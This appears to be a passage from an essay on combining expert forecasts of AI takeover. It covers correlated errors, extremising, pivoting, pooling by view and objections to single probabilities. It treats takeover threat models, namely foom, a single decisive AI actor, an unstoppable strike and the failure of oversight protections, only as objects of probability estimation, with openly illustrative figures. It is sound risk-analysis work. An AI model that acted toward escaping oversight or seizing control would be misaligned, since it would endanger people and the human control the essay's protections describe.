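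Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

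These are correlations between forecasts, but the formula requires correlations between errors. Two excellent weather forecasters agree closely because both are nearly right, even if their small errors are unrelated. The correlation between belief in foom and belief in an unstoppable strike isn't a correlation between errors either, because it compares answers to two questions rather than the errors of two people. To estimate ρ for takeover forecasters, researchers would need their forecasts on many questions with known answers, and would have to assume that their errors on takeover are about as correlated as their errors on those questions.

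Broomell and Budescu's model suggests that how much people agree depends mostly on the clues they use. Two people who rely on entirely different clues will still agree as much as the clues do. For example, one person might rely on the gap between humans and chimpanzees and another on the short human genome. Both are arguing from the human brain, so if brains are a poor guide to AI, both will be wrong.

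Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, points out that most mathematical methods for combining forecasts assume that experts are independent. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied expert panels whose questions now have answers and found that how much experts agreed did not predict how well the panel performed, so agreement can't replace a check on accuracy. Dependence between the experts' central estimates made the panels worse on one measure of performance but better on another.

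### Pushing the pool away from 50%

If ten people have each seen a different piece of evidence for something, each will be only moderately confident, but someone who had seen all ten pieces would be very confident. An average of the ten forecasts is then too cautious. *Extremising* corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1:

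$$\text{new odds} = (\text{pooled odds})^{a}$$

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why the right power depends on what people have seen. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The combined forecast should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips, which means raising odds of 2:1 to the power of 2. Someone who has only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies.

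Private information can make even more difference than this. Suppose three people are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two see only their own cards, and each estimates the chance that the third has the king. If both say 50%, neither of them has the king, so the third person certainly does, but any average of the two forecasts would still be 50%.

Satopää and colleagues also model larger groups. If N forecasters all use the same amount of information and any two share a proportion λ of it, the right amount of extremising depends largely on

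$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

This is Clemen and Winkler's formula with shared information in place of correlated errors. If people share all their information, the formula equals 1 and their combined forecast should not be extremised. On 123 political questions answered by superforecasters, a method based on the model had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the log-odds pool and 0.132 for the linear pool. But forecasts from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremising. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to the teams being well informed and working together.

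Extremising can therefore mislead badly when a community shares its main arguments. With a power of 1.5, the believers' 72.9% becomes 82%. If they all took the compact view from the same few books, no new evidence supports that nine-point increase. The same power would reduce the log-odds pool of both camps from 4.9% to 1.2%.

Pushing away from 50% also assumes that 50% is where people would have started. Suppose everyone would have put an event at 1% without any special evidence, and two people with separate evidence each say 10%. Each must have evidence that favours the event by 11:1, because it moved their odds from 1:99 to 1:9. Together their evidence favours the event by 121:1, which makes the probability 55%. Squaring their pooled odds gives 1.2% instead. For takeover, people also disagree about the starting point, so even the direction of the correction is in doubt.

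Forecasting groups can choose a power by looking at past questions, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. Even where past questions exist, a power chosen this way may not work for long. Metaculus forecasts were too cautious before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so a power that suited the early forecasts would have been too high for the later ones.

### Asking people what others will say

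Palley and Soll propose a different correction in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). If everyone starts from the same public information and some people also have private information, averaging their forecasts gives the public information too much weight, no matter how many people are asked.

In their method, called *pivoting*, each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's. People with private information expect others to be closer to the public view than they are. The difference between the average estimate f and the average prediction g therefore shows which way the private information points. The simplest version moves the forecast by that difference:

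$$\text{pivoted forecast} = f + (f-g)$$

Suppose people give a takeover 30% on average but expect others to say 25%. Pivoting adds the 5-point difference to the average, giving 35%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends adding twice the difference, which gives 40%. He proves that, under his assumptions about the crowd, this is the largest correction of its kind that never does worse on average than the plain mean of a large crowd. In data from twelve experiments on subjects such as calorie counts, basketball and trivia, it beat the plain mean every time, though in two cases the difference could have been due to chance.

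One of those two experiments is the closest to the takeover debate, because the people with extra information all had the same extra information, as believers in the compact view would if they all relied on one argument. Pivoting also can't detect a false premise that everybody shares. If people know that others rely on the same argument, f equals g and the correction is zero, whether the argument is good or bad.

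### Pooling by view

Another option is to stop counting people and count explanations. Give each view of intelligence a weight, which is the probability that it is correct, and ask how likely a takeover would be if it were:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,P(\text{takeover} \mid v)$$

The arithmetic is the same as for a linear pool, but each view counts once no matter how many people hold it. The numbers in this example are made up, except for the two camps' forecasts.

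| View | Weight | Chance of takeover if it is correct | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact view | 20% | 72.9% | 14.6% |
| Intelligence is complicated, but automated research improves it very fast | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Many-parts view, with slow progress outside the laboratory | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| None of these | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.1% |

The second row is needed because *AI 2027* forecasts a fast takeover without assuming that intelligence is simple. With only two views, that forecast would have to go under a theory it doesn't rely on.

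Suppose a group has 20 believers and 80 doubters. Pooling by person, with a linear pool, gives a forecast of 14.7%. If a course then brings in 100 more believers, that forecast rises to 43.8%. With pooling by view, the newcomers would not change the forecast unless they had found new evidence. They can still improve the estimate for their own view, for example by noticing that it leaves out a way for defenders to respond.

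People who hold off-diagonal positions are especially useful for this. Somebody who accepts the compact view but thinks rival states would sabotage the leader belongs in the first row and would lower its 72.9%. If everyone forecasting that row accepts the whole scenario, the row will reflect all their beliefs about the scenario rather than what follows from the compact view. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive lead without foom relies on secrecy, so it is relevant to the other rows and to forecasts of a single decisive actor.

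A person can be unsure which view of intelligence is correct. They might give the compact view a 30% chance, and put the chance of takeover at 50% if that view is correct and 2% if it isn't, which makes 16.4% overall. Researchers can ask for those three numbers instead of sorting people into camps. They can then combine the estimates about intelligence separately from the estimates of takeover risk in each case, and put each question to the people who know most about it.

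### Choosing the weights

The easiest way to weight views is by how many people hold them, but this brings back the original problem, because the count depends on whom a community recruits and who stays. The count is still some evidence. If a hundred neuroscientists checked the claim that the cortex runs one learning algorithm and ninety rejected it, the compact view should lose weight, though less than if the ninety had reached their conclusions independently.

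Track records avoid that problem but are hard to use for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better one score higher under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. We therefore can't use a record on ordinary questions to decide whether to trust someone who says 0.1% over someone who says 1%.

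Scoring the views themselves on nearer events may be easier. Suppose the compact view gave a result a 30% probability and the many-parts view gave it 60%. If the result occurs, a 20% weight on the compact view falls to 11% (0.06 ÷ 0.54), and the two-camp forecast falls from 14.7% to 8.2%. This works only if people write down what each view predicts beforehand, because predictions are hard to reconstruct later, as in the arguments about who won the 2008 debate.

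The remaining option is to judge the arguments directly, which uses the most relevant evidence but depends heavily on the judge. Someone who has spent years in one community will probably find its arguments more natural. They could reduce this problem by weighting separate premises, such as how similar the brain is to a future AI, before working out what the weights imply for takeover. If the result seemed far from what headcount or track record would suggest, that would be a reason to recheck it.

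### How one finding moves three forecasts

If a view of intelligence lies behind all three beliefs, then evidence about intelligence should change all of them. Let G mean that the compact view is correct, and let B be foom, a single decisive actor or an unstoppable strike. If the evidence bears on B only through G, then

$$\text{change in } P(B) = \text{change in } P(G) \times \bigl[P(B \mid G) - P(B \mid \text{not } G)\bigr]$$

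Suppose a forecaster gives the compact view a 20% probability. Neuroscientists then discover that the cortex uses many specialised learning methods, which the forecaster thinks is almost five times as likely if the compact view is wrong as if it is right. The forecaster's probability for the view falls to 5%.

| | If the compact view is correct | If it is wrong | Forecast before | Forecast after |
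|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | 80% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Single decisive actor | 70% | 15% | 26% | 18% |
| Unstoppable strike | 75% | 20% | 31% | 23% |

All three figures fall, although the discovery does not directly concern rivals or defences. The figure for foom falls most because foom depends most on the view. A forecaster who lowered only the first figure would need a separate reason for leaving the other two unchanged, such as expecting engineered pandemics to be unstoppable however AI works.

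The discovery should matter much less to someone who expects a fast takeover because they think AI will automate research. If they gave up all three beliefs anyway, those beliefs probably depended on the compact view more than they realised. Narrower evidence should affect fewer beliefs. For example, learning that rivals copy new methods within a week bears mainly on whether there will be a single winner.

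A common cause also affects how to score forecasters later. If intelligence turns out to be complicated and none of the three events happens, a believer will have been wrong three times because of one mistake. Likewise, someone who gets all three right may have done so because of one good idea.

### Reasons not to give a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, but no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with records of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Combining these estimates may not help, because most forecasters could share the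 same bias.

They don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a survey average doesn't provide one. They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know that. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader pointed out that the forecasts don't make clear what forecasters assume about precautions. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But companies make AI more controllable as part of making it useful,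 so it isn't clear what "if nobody does anything" would mean for AI.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that some of the danger is uncertainty rather than risk. Risk here means that the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty means that nobody knows them or that they may not even be defined. He discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections fail: technical limits, a ban, AI with safe goals, and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

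But there may be protections that nobody has thought of. If we add one for "anything else" and give it a 50% chance of failing, the result halves to about 3.1%. If "anything else" contains four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown part a number, or even a range, and so none for the total.

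He also shows that the known protections depend on one another. If half the possible oversight methods use AI with safe goals, those methods are useless once the attempt to build such AI has failed, and the 6.25% rises to 9.4%. A failed ban could also leave researchers less prepared for an AI that somebody builds anyway.

The first example assumes that every unknown factor is a protection. Unknown ways for the known protections to fail would push the figure up instead. Pooling by view has the same problem in its "none of these" row, but the possible error is limited if we can agree on that row's weight. With a weight of 10%, the total must lie between 18.6% and 28.6%, whatever the row's forecast is. Grossi would doubt that we can know the weight.

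A group could report a separate forecast for each view, giving takeover a 72.9% chance if the compact view is correct and a 0.1% chance if the many-parts view is, and let readers supply the weights. If it considers only those two views and gives the compact view a 10% to 30% chance of being correct, it could instead report a range of 7% to 22%. Readers would learn much more from either report than from 14.7% alone about why people disagree and what evidence would change the forecast.

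Somebody who has to decide still needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if a takeover were coming. It is worth buying if the chance of takeover is above 5%. In the two-camp example, that means giving the compact view a weight of more than about 7%. People who put that weight at 10% and 40% can agree to buy the safeguard without agreeing on a forecast. This comparison is less useful when the loss is enormous. If the loss were 2,000, even the doubters' 0.1% would justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme form of such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on any probability, however small.
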